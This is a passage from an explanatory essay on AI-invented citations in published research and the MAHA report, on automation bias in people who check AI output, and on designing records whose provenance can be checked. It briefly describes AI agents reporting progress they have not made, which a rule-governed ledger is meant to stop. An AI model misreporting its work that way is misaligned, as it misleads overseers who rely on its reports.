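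Pure inventions made up only 0.6% of these errors, or fewer than two in every 1,000 references. In 77% of the errors, the model gave a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different paper. The title beside that number may still belong to a real paper that supports the sentence, so a wrong number alone doesn't justify Yesil Science's description of this as citing real papers for claims they don't support.

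A cited title may also belong to no real paper. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, the older model GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references. It supplied a DOI, a permanent link to a publication, for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those links opened a real but unrelated article. Someone who checked only whether the links opened an article would have accepted most of the invented references.

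Other recent results vary widely. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, by Shi and colleagues, reports invented-reference rates from 2.9% to 36.8% across six medical research systems. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic guidelines, reports that 49.34% of citations were fully correct. That study counted a small typing error the same as a wrong paper, and a single medical student graded each response. It also didn't check whether the papers supported the recommendations, so its figure is an upper limit on how many citations a doctor could use. None of these newer tests replaces SourceCheckup, because a model could get every title and number right and still cite the antidepressant review for a claim about therapy.

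### Invented references in published papers

Authors and editors remove some false references before publication, so tests of models can't show how many reach journals. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, audited 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. The papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The audit had four steps:

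1. Keep the references that carry a PubMed number, which left 97.1 million of 125.6 million.
2. Compare each reference with PubMed's record for that number and flag any mismatch.
3. Remove formatting problems and loosely worded titles, using automatic rules and the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.
4. Search for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and count a reference as invented only if none of them lists it.

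This left 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, but they didn't measure how many invented references it missed. It could have missed many, because an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, and the audit could find it only if somebody had attached another paper's number to it.

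Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched by title instead, so they didn't need a number. They checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. Some real references fail to match, for example because no database lists the source, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models spread as a baseline and treated any later excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references. Across all four collections, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

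The two audits found very different rates of invented references in the same archive. Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found a few months later. They required a PubMed number, which probably explains much of the gap. But the excess could also include real references that became harder to match after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI.

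Matching errors can be very large. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. A later check of the papers' source files found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Most of the untraced citations were to real works, but software had misread them from PDFs. Subtracting a baseline protects against this kind of error as long as the software misreads papers at a constant rate.

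In both audits, the steep rise starts in mid-2024, which fits the spread of AI writing tools but doesn't prove that they caused it. In an interview with 林 (2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz also pointed to weak checks at journals and to paper mills, which sell ready-made papers. In the worst case Topaz described, 18 of the 30 references checked in one cancer surgery paper were invented. Such papers are unusual, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with a few false references among many good ones.

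Careful authors can miss invented references too. Topaz used an AI tool to polish a commentary and checked every reference, but the journal's editor questioned one that the tool had invented. Topaz began the research after this.

Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, The Decoder reports, and clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. Part of the difference may arise because reviews cite more sources and the audit counted per paper.

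It's unclear whether the rise has continued through 2026. In November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references "may be a thing of the past", and the low rate that Shin and colleagues found is consistent with that. But in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, from October, every AI tool except OpenEvidence still invented some references. Topaz puts the time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, so any improvement would appear in journals months late.

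### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The MAHA report, from a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. NOTUS found that seven of the report's sources didn't appear to exist. One was a study of adolescent anxiety credited to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist who works on the subject but hadn't written the study.

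Some of the real sources didn't support the text either. In a passage about screen time and children's sleep, the report cited a study of college students. Another invented reference, on asthma drugs, named the lung specialist Harold Farber as its first author. Farber had done similar research, but it wouldn't have adequately supported the report's national conclusion because it covered only a single Texas insurance programme, with data from 2011 to 2015. Farber called that conclusion an overgeneralisation.

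Kennard and Manto (2025) report in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that the White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI. Experts told Tuquero (2025) that the errors were typical of AI, but this does not prove that AI was used (*How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*).

The government replaced all seven references within days. Two of the replacements were real studies by the authors named in the invented references, and the other five were completely different. Tuquero found that the new sources supported the report's findings, some of which the revision had reworded. The provenance may still be wrong, because if the writers kept a claim and looked for a source afterwards, the footnote would wrongly imply that the claim came from that source.

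### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

References misled readers long before language models. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to the claim, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and the protein injures them. Greenberg collected every statement of the claim in 242 papers, linked each one to the papers it cited, and compared what the two said. The resulting network had 675 citations and several kinds of distortion:

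- **Bias:** four papers from one laboratory had data supporting the claim, and six papers had data that weakened it. The four received 94% of the 214 citations to these data.
- **Diversion:** one study found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation.
- **Transmutation:** some papers stated as fact that amyloid builds up before other damage appears, and cited papers that had only suggested it.
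- **Dead ends:** of 37 citations for that same point about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss it.

Transmutation is what happened to 14 March in the consultant's plan, where the date stayed the same while a suggestion became a decision.

Reviews then repeated the claim without adding data, which Greenberg calls amplification. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all citation paths (chains of citations from paper to paper). Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold.

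The second number sounds more alarming than it should, because a few citations can form many paths. If ten papers cite a review that cites three data papers, those 13 citations form 43 paths, 13 direct and 30 through the review. The count shows how often papers repeated the claim, which is only a rough guide to how many researchers believed it.

Greenberg did not test the claim experimentally, and acknowledges that people can reasonably read the same statement differently. The neglect of the six critical papers may not have been deliberate, since researchers who get a negative result have little to write about in later papers. The study covers only one claim. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, which looked at papers on the chemical bisphenol A, found a much milder bias, with papers that found harm 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones.

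### Copied misprints

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury looked for copied references using only typing errors, so they didn't have to interpret what papers meant, as Greenberg did. In 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper, they found 196 misprints, but only 45 different ones. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. They reasoned that people who repeat someone else's misprint have copied the reference without consulting the original.

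If the 45 people who first made each error had all read the paper and the other 151 hadn't, the share of readers, R, would be D/T = 45/196, or about 23%, where D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total. But some of the 45 may have made a new error while copying. In a fuller model, each new author reads the original with probability R, otherwise copies the reference from an earlier paper, and in either case may add a misprint. Once the misprint rate has settled, with N citations in total,

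R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22.

Dropping the assumption that the rate has settled gives 0.17, so they conclude that about 20% of citing authors read the original.

"Read" here includes anyone who checked the reference in a reliable database. One objection is that people can copy a reference and also read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that most of those readers would have noticed the misprint, but a wrong page number seems easy to miss.

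Their argument against coincidence also contains an error. They put the number of possible one-digit errors in a four-digit page number at 10,000, but there are only 36, nine wrong digits in each of four positions. Some authors must have made the same error independently, so the true share of readers is probably higher than 20%. But coincidence can hardly explain the 78 identical errors. Even if all 196 misprints were one-digit errors in the page number, an even spread would give about five of each.

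An older study by Broadus seems to conflict with Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate. Of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted, 23% repeated the error. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury respond that the references in the other papers could have been copied from somewhere else. That is possible, but it leaves the true amount of copying uncertain.

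### Whether invented references spread

Real but bad papers clearly spread through citations. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* classed 17 of 299 reviews as heavily contaminated because they cited at least three paper-mill articles. A US federal rule on health conditions linked to the World Trade Center cited one of those 17 reviews. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that suspected paper-mill studies also turn up in clinical guidelines and patents.

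The evidence mostly shows that invented references appear and stay. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the affected papers, although many were recent. One pharmacy journal had left a reference to a nonexistent *Nature* article in a paper for a year, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

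Zhao, Wang and colleagues also tracked 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Some of these may have been real sources missing from the databases, which editors had no reason to remove. The figure measures how often references persisted within the same paper, not whether they spread to anyone else's work.

The best sign that invented references spread comes from the same study. Google Scholar creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and the researchers found a growing number of these entries for works that don't exist. Authors may be copying invented references from each other, as they copied the misprints. But identical inventions are weaker evidence of copying than identical misprints, because two authors who ask the same model about the same topic may get the same false title.

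The audit could also have undercounted copying. It treated a reference as valid if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title, so an invented reference that had spread widely enough would have been counted as valid.

At least one invented reference seems not to have spread at first. When NOTUS searched for the exact title of the asthma study cited in the MAHA report, the only result was the report itself. To show that such a reference had spread, researchers would need to trace citations, as Greenberg did for the amyloid claim, and find later papers that cite the paper containing the false reference and repeat that reference, ideally with the same misprint.

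## Why the person who signs misses the error

The consultant can fail to catch the 14 March entry in at least two ways. They might approve the plan without opening the conversation behind it. Or they might read an email in which the client mentions 7 March and decide the email must be out of date because the plan gives a different date.

Approving without opening the source may be automation complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Dismissing the email is automation bias, which is following the system's output over other evidence, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. A reminder to open the source may help people who don't look, but it does little for those who look and still side with the assistant.

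In practice, complacency and automation bias overlap. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the bias weak when people don't consult contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they know of the evidence and override it. They consider weak bias close to complacency and link it to negligence. Both kinds require available contrary evidence, so approving meeting notes that match a faulty transcript is a mistake but not automation bias.

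### Experiments in flight simulators

Most of what psychologists know about complacency comes from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the others.

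After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine did much worse. On average, they caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine varied caught about four fifths. The constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout, so complacency doesn't seem to require an excellent system. It may only require one that behaves the same way for long enough. An assistant that writes similar entries in the same format every week would behave this way.

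When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Someone who reviews a project plan between two phone calls is more like the busy pilots. But undivided attention doesn't always prevent automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found it in medical tasks that people did one at a time.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events, which allowed errors of omission, and gave a wrong instruction on another six, which allowed errors of commission. The table shows how many events each group handled correctly on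 average. Some of the figures come from subtracting the published averages and counting any response to an unannounced event as correct.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it didn't announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance, but people who had it missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for people who had to watch the gauges themselves. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

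If these gains and losses per event stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. People can therefore benefit from the aid overall even if they check it so poorly that they miss most of its wrong instructions.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that both complacency and bias result from trusting a system too much. Skitka and colleagues put more weight on people saving mental effort by using the system's message as a substitute for looking. The students' estimates support the second explanation, at least for this experiment. They followed the aid even though they underrated it, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. A consultant who says "I know it makes mistakes" may be no less likely to miss one.

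### Training, experience and accountability

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) combined four healthcare studies that compared people who received wrong computer advice with people who received none. With the advice, 54% of decisions were wrong (231 of 427), compared with 42% without it (172 of 407). The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. Most of the people who were wrong with the advice would probably have been wrong without it, so attributing every agreement with bad advice to automation bias would greatly exaggerate its effect.

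A better measure is how often people abandon a right answer after seeing the advice. Goddard found four studies that reported this happening in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, the system raised correct answers from 29% to 50% overall but turned 7% from right to wrong.

The evidence on experience is mixed. Less experienced people tended to follow wrong advice more often, but they also gained most from good advice. Experience with a particular system could make monitoring worse, because people got used to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammogram study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped a lot, but when the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases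 wrong. Their accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, while that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice alone doesn't cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent bias. Goddard's review found somewhat more encouraging results. Training reduced complacency fairly clearly, while for bias one study found a benefit and another found none. Perhaps training can get people to look more often without changing which source they believe when two conflict.

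A signature is supposed to help by making someone accountable. Two studies in Goddard's review found that making people accountable reduced bias. A third found that imposing accountability made no difference, but that people who already felt accountable made fewer errors. If the third study is right, a signature box will do little for someone who treats signing as a formality.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

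In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as an airport screener searches a bag. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This is called the rare-target effect. People learn how long a search is worth continuing, so they give up sooner when almost every search finds nothing. They also seem to want stronger evidence before saying they have found something.

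Some of the misses may be slips of the finger by people who have pressed "nothing there" many times in a row. In a 2007 study, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But Wolfe's group later found that radiologists missed about 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening and 12% when half of the cases had cancer, a difference that is hard to attribute to such slips.

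No one seems to have measured the effect for project plans or ledgers, but it suggests that an improving assistant will get less effective checking. Suppose an assistant improves from one error in 20 entries to one in 1,000, and its user reads 10,000 entries. The detection rates here are assumptions:

| Error rate | Share of errors the user catches | Errors made | Errors missed | Entries read per error caught |
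|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 10 | 2 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 10 | 7 | 3,333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 10 | 10 | None caught |

If the assistant's errors fall from 500 to 10 while the user's detection rate falls from 80% to 30%, the number of missed errors falls from 100 to 7. That is a factor of about 14 rather than 50, but still a large improvement. Even a user who stopped checking altogether would miss only 10 errors. Complacency could cancel out the whole improvement only if the user had originally caught more than 98% of the errors, and so missed fewer than 10 of the 500.

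So a better assistant doesn't make records worse by leading people to stop paying attention, but the gain can still disappear if the user hands over more work. At 30% detection, an assistant that writes 14 times as many entries leaves about as many errors as the old one did. The remaining errors may also last longer and have more records derived from them, since a user who finds nothing for months has little reason to reread old entries.

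The comparison with visual search probably understates how hard it is to check a record. Anyone who looks at a picture long enough can see the tool in it, but "The client moved the delivery to 14 March" looks the same whether or not it is true, so someone who reads only the plan could spend an hour on it and still miss the error.

### Clinicians checking drafts and advice

People also miss errors that are fairly common. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and another treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*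 reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that at least 13 of the 20 missed each one. Still, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit to a record is therefore weak evidence that the editor checked it, and so is the time that clinicians spend editing an AI scribe's notes.

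The simulation was small and had no group writing replies without drafts, so it can't show how many of these errors the physicians would have made themselves. They also had no real patients to worry about. But more than a fifth of the drafts had a serious error, and a physician could find most of these errors using medical knowledge and the patient's message. To find a statement attributed to the wrong speaker or a suggestion recorded as a decision, the physician would usually have to open another document. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

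Trials of diagnosis better isolate the effect of wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All the physicians had AI training and could choose whether to consult the advice, which came from ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. The control group received error-free advice, while the other group received deliberate errors in some of its advice. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the other. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

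Patel describes this as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had access to AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the errors. Patel also concludes that automation bias is too deep for training to correct. That may be true, but a trial in which everybody had training can't show it, because untrained physicians might have done even worse.

People also find it hard to tell afterwards whether the advice helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI use improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

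Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though less direct. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Given Biro's results, the frequent edits are less reassuring than they seem, but the low use suggests that clinicians were selective. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which specialists received help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier couldn't distinguish their notes from those of colleagues without it, so there was no sign that they copied the chatbot's text wholesale. But this test compares the two sets of notes overall and could easily miss a few copied errors.

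These studies concern medical content. No one seems to have tested how many accountants or project managers notice when an AI-written record gives a correct value but a false origin. The rates above are a guide to the general problem, but they may not hold for provenance errors.

### Why memory is a weak check

Unlike a judge or a later doctor, the consultant took part in the conversation about 14 March. This gives them an apparent advantage, since they might expect to remember who suggested the date.

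In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory in 184 people. Each person came up with 40 short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They worked with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and alone for the rest. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said where the idea and the wording had come from, and how sure they were.

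| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% | 85 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 79 |
| Person alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80 |
| With AI | Person alone | 37.7% | 80 |

When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they credited it to themselves more often than not, which is less accurate than guessing at random. They were about as confident as in the other cases involving AI, and among these cases, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. Their confidence therefore didn't help them decide which items to look up.

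People remembered the source of the wording better, with 79% to 92% correct across the four conditions. They often used the style of a sentence as a clue, which works for wording but can mislead about ideas. If the consultant writes "as discussed, delivery on the 14th" in an email to the subcontractor, the sentence will sound like the consultant, and nothing in its style will show that the date came from the assistant.

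The study overstates the confusion in one respect. An idea counted as made "with AI" whenever the person had to use the chatbot, but some people may have thought of the idea themselves and only used the chatbot to phrase it. Ideas about ocean plastic also matter less to people than a client's deadline, and fewer surrounding events help people remember them. A consultant might well do better at remembering where a date came from if it caused an argument. A date that nobody discussed, like 14 March, is closer to the ideas in the experiment.

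People also falsely recognize things they haven't seen. When unseen sentences were about a problem they knew, people said they had worked on 39% of them, even though each contained a distinctive made-up name. For unfamiliar problems, the share was 18%. An entry about a decision that nobody made could therefore seem familiar simply because the reader knows the project.

The language models that Ranjan and colleagues tested tended to credit their own words to the user after a delay, and people in this study tended to credit the AI's ideas to themselves after rewording them. Both errors make an assistant's suggestion look like a human decision. If the assistant records 14 March as agreed and the consultant remembers agreeing to it, the match is weak evidence that the date was agreed, because both may have misattributed the same message.

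### A lawyer who had a warning

Some people sign without checking even when they know the assistant has made errors. On 18 May 2026, Jerry Edwards Jr., a federal judge in Louisiana, sanctioned a lawyer who had used Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence from a personal injury case. A law clerk had found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*.

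The judge found seven quotations that either weren't in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The lawyer had believed Claude's output was accurate. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but also granted part of the motion.

The clerk's check found errors, which should have made the lawyer expect more. Instead, the lawyer seems to have assumed that correcting those errors was enough. But asking for the quotations to be fixed produces a new draft, which can contain new errors, and the clerk had checked only the old one. Anyone who gives an assistant a list of mistakes and gets back a clean-looking file is in the same position.

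A few weeks later, Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a civil suit over briefs that cited nonexistent cases. AFP reports that four lawyers had to pay $8,000 in total and that two of them may not appear in that district for two years. Aycock warned about lawyers who act as a "rubberstamp" when they serve as local counsel for an out-of-town team. When several people sign a document, each can assume that another has read it.

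### When checking less is reasonable

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed error doesn't prove complacency. A person with several things to monitor should look less often at the ones that seldom fail, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when an error occurs. To call a person complacent, researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would, and most experiments don't establish how often an ideal monitor would look.

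The same reasoning applies to a ledger. Let p be the chance that an entry is wrong, d the chance that reading it reveals the error, L the loss if the error stays, and c the cost of reading. Reading the entry is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose reading an entry takes 30 seconds and the consultant's time is worth €60 an hour, so each reading costs €0.50. If one entry in 20 has an error and the consultant catches 80% of errors, reading is worthwhile when a missed error would cost more than €12.50. If one entry in 1,000 has an error and the consultant catches 30%, a missed error would have to cost more than about €1,670. By that standard, the consultant would be right not to read every taxi receipt, and a rule requiring a person to read every entry would waste a lot of time.

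But L is easy to underestimate. Filing the designer's invoice under the wrong client costs the consultant €600 in the first month, which is below the threshold, but after three months of copied entries the unbilled costs exceed it at €1,800. A reader who counts only the amount in front of them leaves out everything the assistant will derive from it.

The consultant also needs an estimate of p, but no longer gets one after they stop checking. A long run without discovered errors could mean either that the assistant is accurate or that the user is inattentive. Telling these apart requires an independent check, such as planting known errors in a sample.

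Reduced checking is easier to defend if it varies with the stakes and increases after errors are found. A consultant who skips taxi receipts but opens the source of every decision credited to a client is saving attention for the entries that matter more, while one who glances at both for two seconds probably isn't. After finding a false entry, a reasonable checker would look more closely at similar entries for a while. The Louisiana lawyer learned that the draft contained invented quotations and then checked less than the clerk had, which no plausible estimate of the error rate could justify. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a system's advice after seeing it err, even where it outperforms them.

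Moray and Inagaki's argument works best when the person who saves time by checking less also bears the loss, as a pilot does when he misses a failing gauge on the plane he is flying. A lawyer who skips a check saves an hour, but the opposing side and the court spend many. A clinician approves a note in seconds, and a patient may live with the consequences. Signers can therefore check enough to suit themselves but far too little for everyone who relies on their signature, many of whom will check less because somebody has already signed.

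## What a record must keep so that it can be checked

People can check an entry's origin only if the record gives it. They check less often when a check takes long and seldom finds anything, and the form of the record affects both. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is wrong, and keeping the source message with each entry cuts a check from 30 seconds to 10 and raises the share of errors caught from 30% to 90%. Checking would then be worthwhile if a missed error cost more than about €185, rather than €1,670. These figures are assumptions, and there seems to be no trial of how many more false origins people catch when they can see the source message.

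### The fields of a checkable entry

The plan has one line about the delivery, under "Decisions": "The client has moved the delivery to 14 March." Here is what that line contains, next to a version someone could check. The message numbers and times are invented.

| Field | Faulty entry | Checkable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Delivery moves to 14 March | Delivery could move to 14 March |
| Exact source passage | None | "I suggest moving the delivery to 14 March" (planning chat, message 41) |
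| Speaker or issuer | The client | The assistant |
| Time of the source | None | 10 February, 15:12 |
| Who wrote the entry, and when | None | The assistant, 10 February, 19:40 |
| Status | Decided | Suggested, no reply |
| Parent entries | None | Entry 12: the client set delivery for 7 March |
| What it replaced | The 7 March date, without a note | Nothing, entry 12 still stands |

Four values of the status field cover most cases: stated, observed, suggested and decided. "Stated" and "observed" correspond to the "Subjective" and "Objective" parts of a clinical note. Each entry should include its own status, so that moving the entry under another heading can't change its status.

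A record needs both the time of the source and the time of the entry. If two messages disagree about a date, the consultant has to know which was sent later, and can't tell that from when the assistant recorded them.

These fields are much more useful if an entry can have the status "decided" only when its source passage comes from someone entitled to decide. Under that rule, the assistant would have needed a message from the client to write the 14 March entry, and there wasn't one. A program can detect an empty source field without understanding the project. The assistant could still attach the wrong message, but anyone who opened it would see the mismatch.

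"Parent entries" can mean the evidence that supports a conclusion or everything that influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates the two because a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The assistant should label which is which, since someone checking an entry needs the evidence for it, while someone repairing the plan needs to know everything that influenced it.

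Current memory software doesn't expose some of the fields needed to govern stored state. Ding and colleagues piloted a test for such state, partly to show which fields those are.

### Five ways to keep the fields

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Every entry, with corrections as new entries | The full history, from which a program computes the current state | A false entry that nobody has corrected |
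| Version history | A copy of the file after each edit | The lines that differ between two versions | Why a line changed, and on whose word |
| Rule-governed ledger | A request to change a field | The change, if it meets fixed conditions | Whether the attached evidence means what the request claims |
| Source link | A claim and the position of a passage | The passage beside the claim | Errors in the source, and passages that don't support the claim |
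| Derivation graph | Each entry and the entries it used | Everything before or after a given entry | Links that nobody recorded |

Bookkeepers already correct ledgers by adding entries. To move the designer's €600 from the retailer to the school, a bookkeeper posts one entry that cancels the original and another that records the amount under the school. This keeps the debits and credits balanced and the mistake visible. An assistant also needs a separate view of the current state, so that its searches skip the cancelled entry.

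When a record has version history, links to it have to point to a particular version. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a reader who quotes an article before its author changes the quoted fact. The author sees both versions as one article, but the quotation matches only the old one. Similarly, a status report should cite version 7 of the plan, not "the plan". Version history also works poorly if the assistant rewrites the whole file at each edit, because the one line whose status changed is hard to find among dozens of rewordings.

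With a rule-governed ledger, the language model no longer edits the record. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a ledger for a group of AI agents that work on research mathematics. Each row has an ID, a task, an owner and a status. Only a central orchestrator can write to the ledger, under fixed conditions; the agents doing the work can't. Software checks that every pending task has an owner. The design is meant to stop agents from using vague language to report progress they haven't made.

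The system solved 11 problems in two months, but that result doesn't show how much the ledger contributed. The closest measured support comes from the configuration-file test, where edits were safest when an ordinary program made them.

The ledger also has no source field, so it could show that somebody settled the delivery date but not on what grounds. The consultant could require a message from the client to be attached before "suggested" changes to "decided". A program can check the sender's address, but that check would also accept a message in which the client wrote, "I'll look at 14 March next week," which doesn't agree to the date.

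A program can find the quoted words in a linked source, but as with court citations, a reader has to judge whether they support the claim. The record should keep a copy of the passage as well as the link, because web pages change and chats disappear.

Of the methods for repairing records, derivation graphs have the best evidence, because even partial links were enough to find nearly all the stale conclusions in the tests by Chae and colleagues. Different programs must agree on what the links mean before they can exchange these graphs.

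### The 14 March entry in W3C PROV

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a common model for recording provenance. The model has three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

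For the 14 March entry, a PROV record could look like this:

- **Entities:** message 41, version 6 of the plan (delivery on 7 March) and version 7 (delivery on 14 March).
- **Activity:** the evening update, which used message 41 and version 6 and generated version 7.
- **Agents:** the assistant, which wrote message 41 and carried out the update, and the consultant, on whose behalf it acted.
- **Derivations:** version 7 is a revision of version 6, and its delivery date derives from message 41.

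Anyone who follows the links back from the new date reaches the assistant and the consultant but not the client. In the primer, a blogger named Betty does much the same with a newspaper chart that looks wrong. She traces it back through the steps that produced it to the government data and finds the person who compiled it.

PROV doesn't define when one thing derives from another, so its users have to make that judgement, which is the hardest one. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it. The painter used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, during the evening update the assistant also read the message about the train receipt, which had no effect on the delivery date. Logging everything the assistant read is easy, but the log wouldn't show which parts affected the result.

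PROV also has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts", so *From Agent Traces to Trust* adds both. A PROV record of the faulty entry could be complete and correct even though the entry was false. The record would help only someone who read it and noticed that the client was missing.

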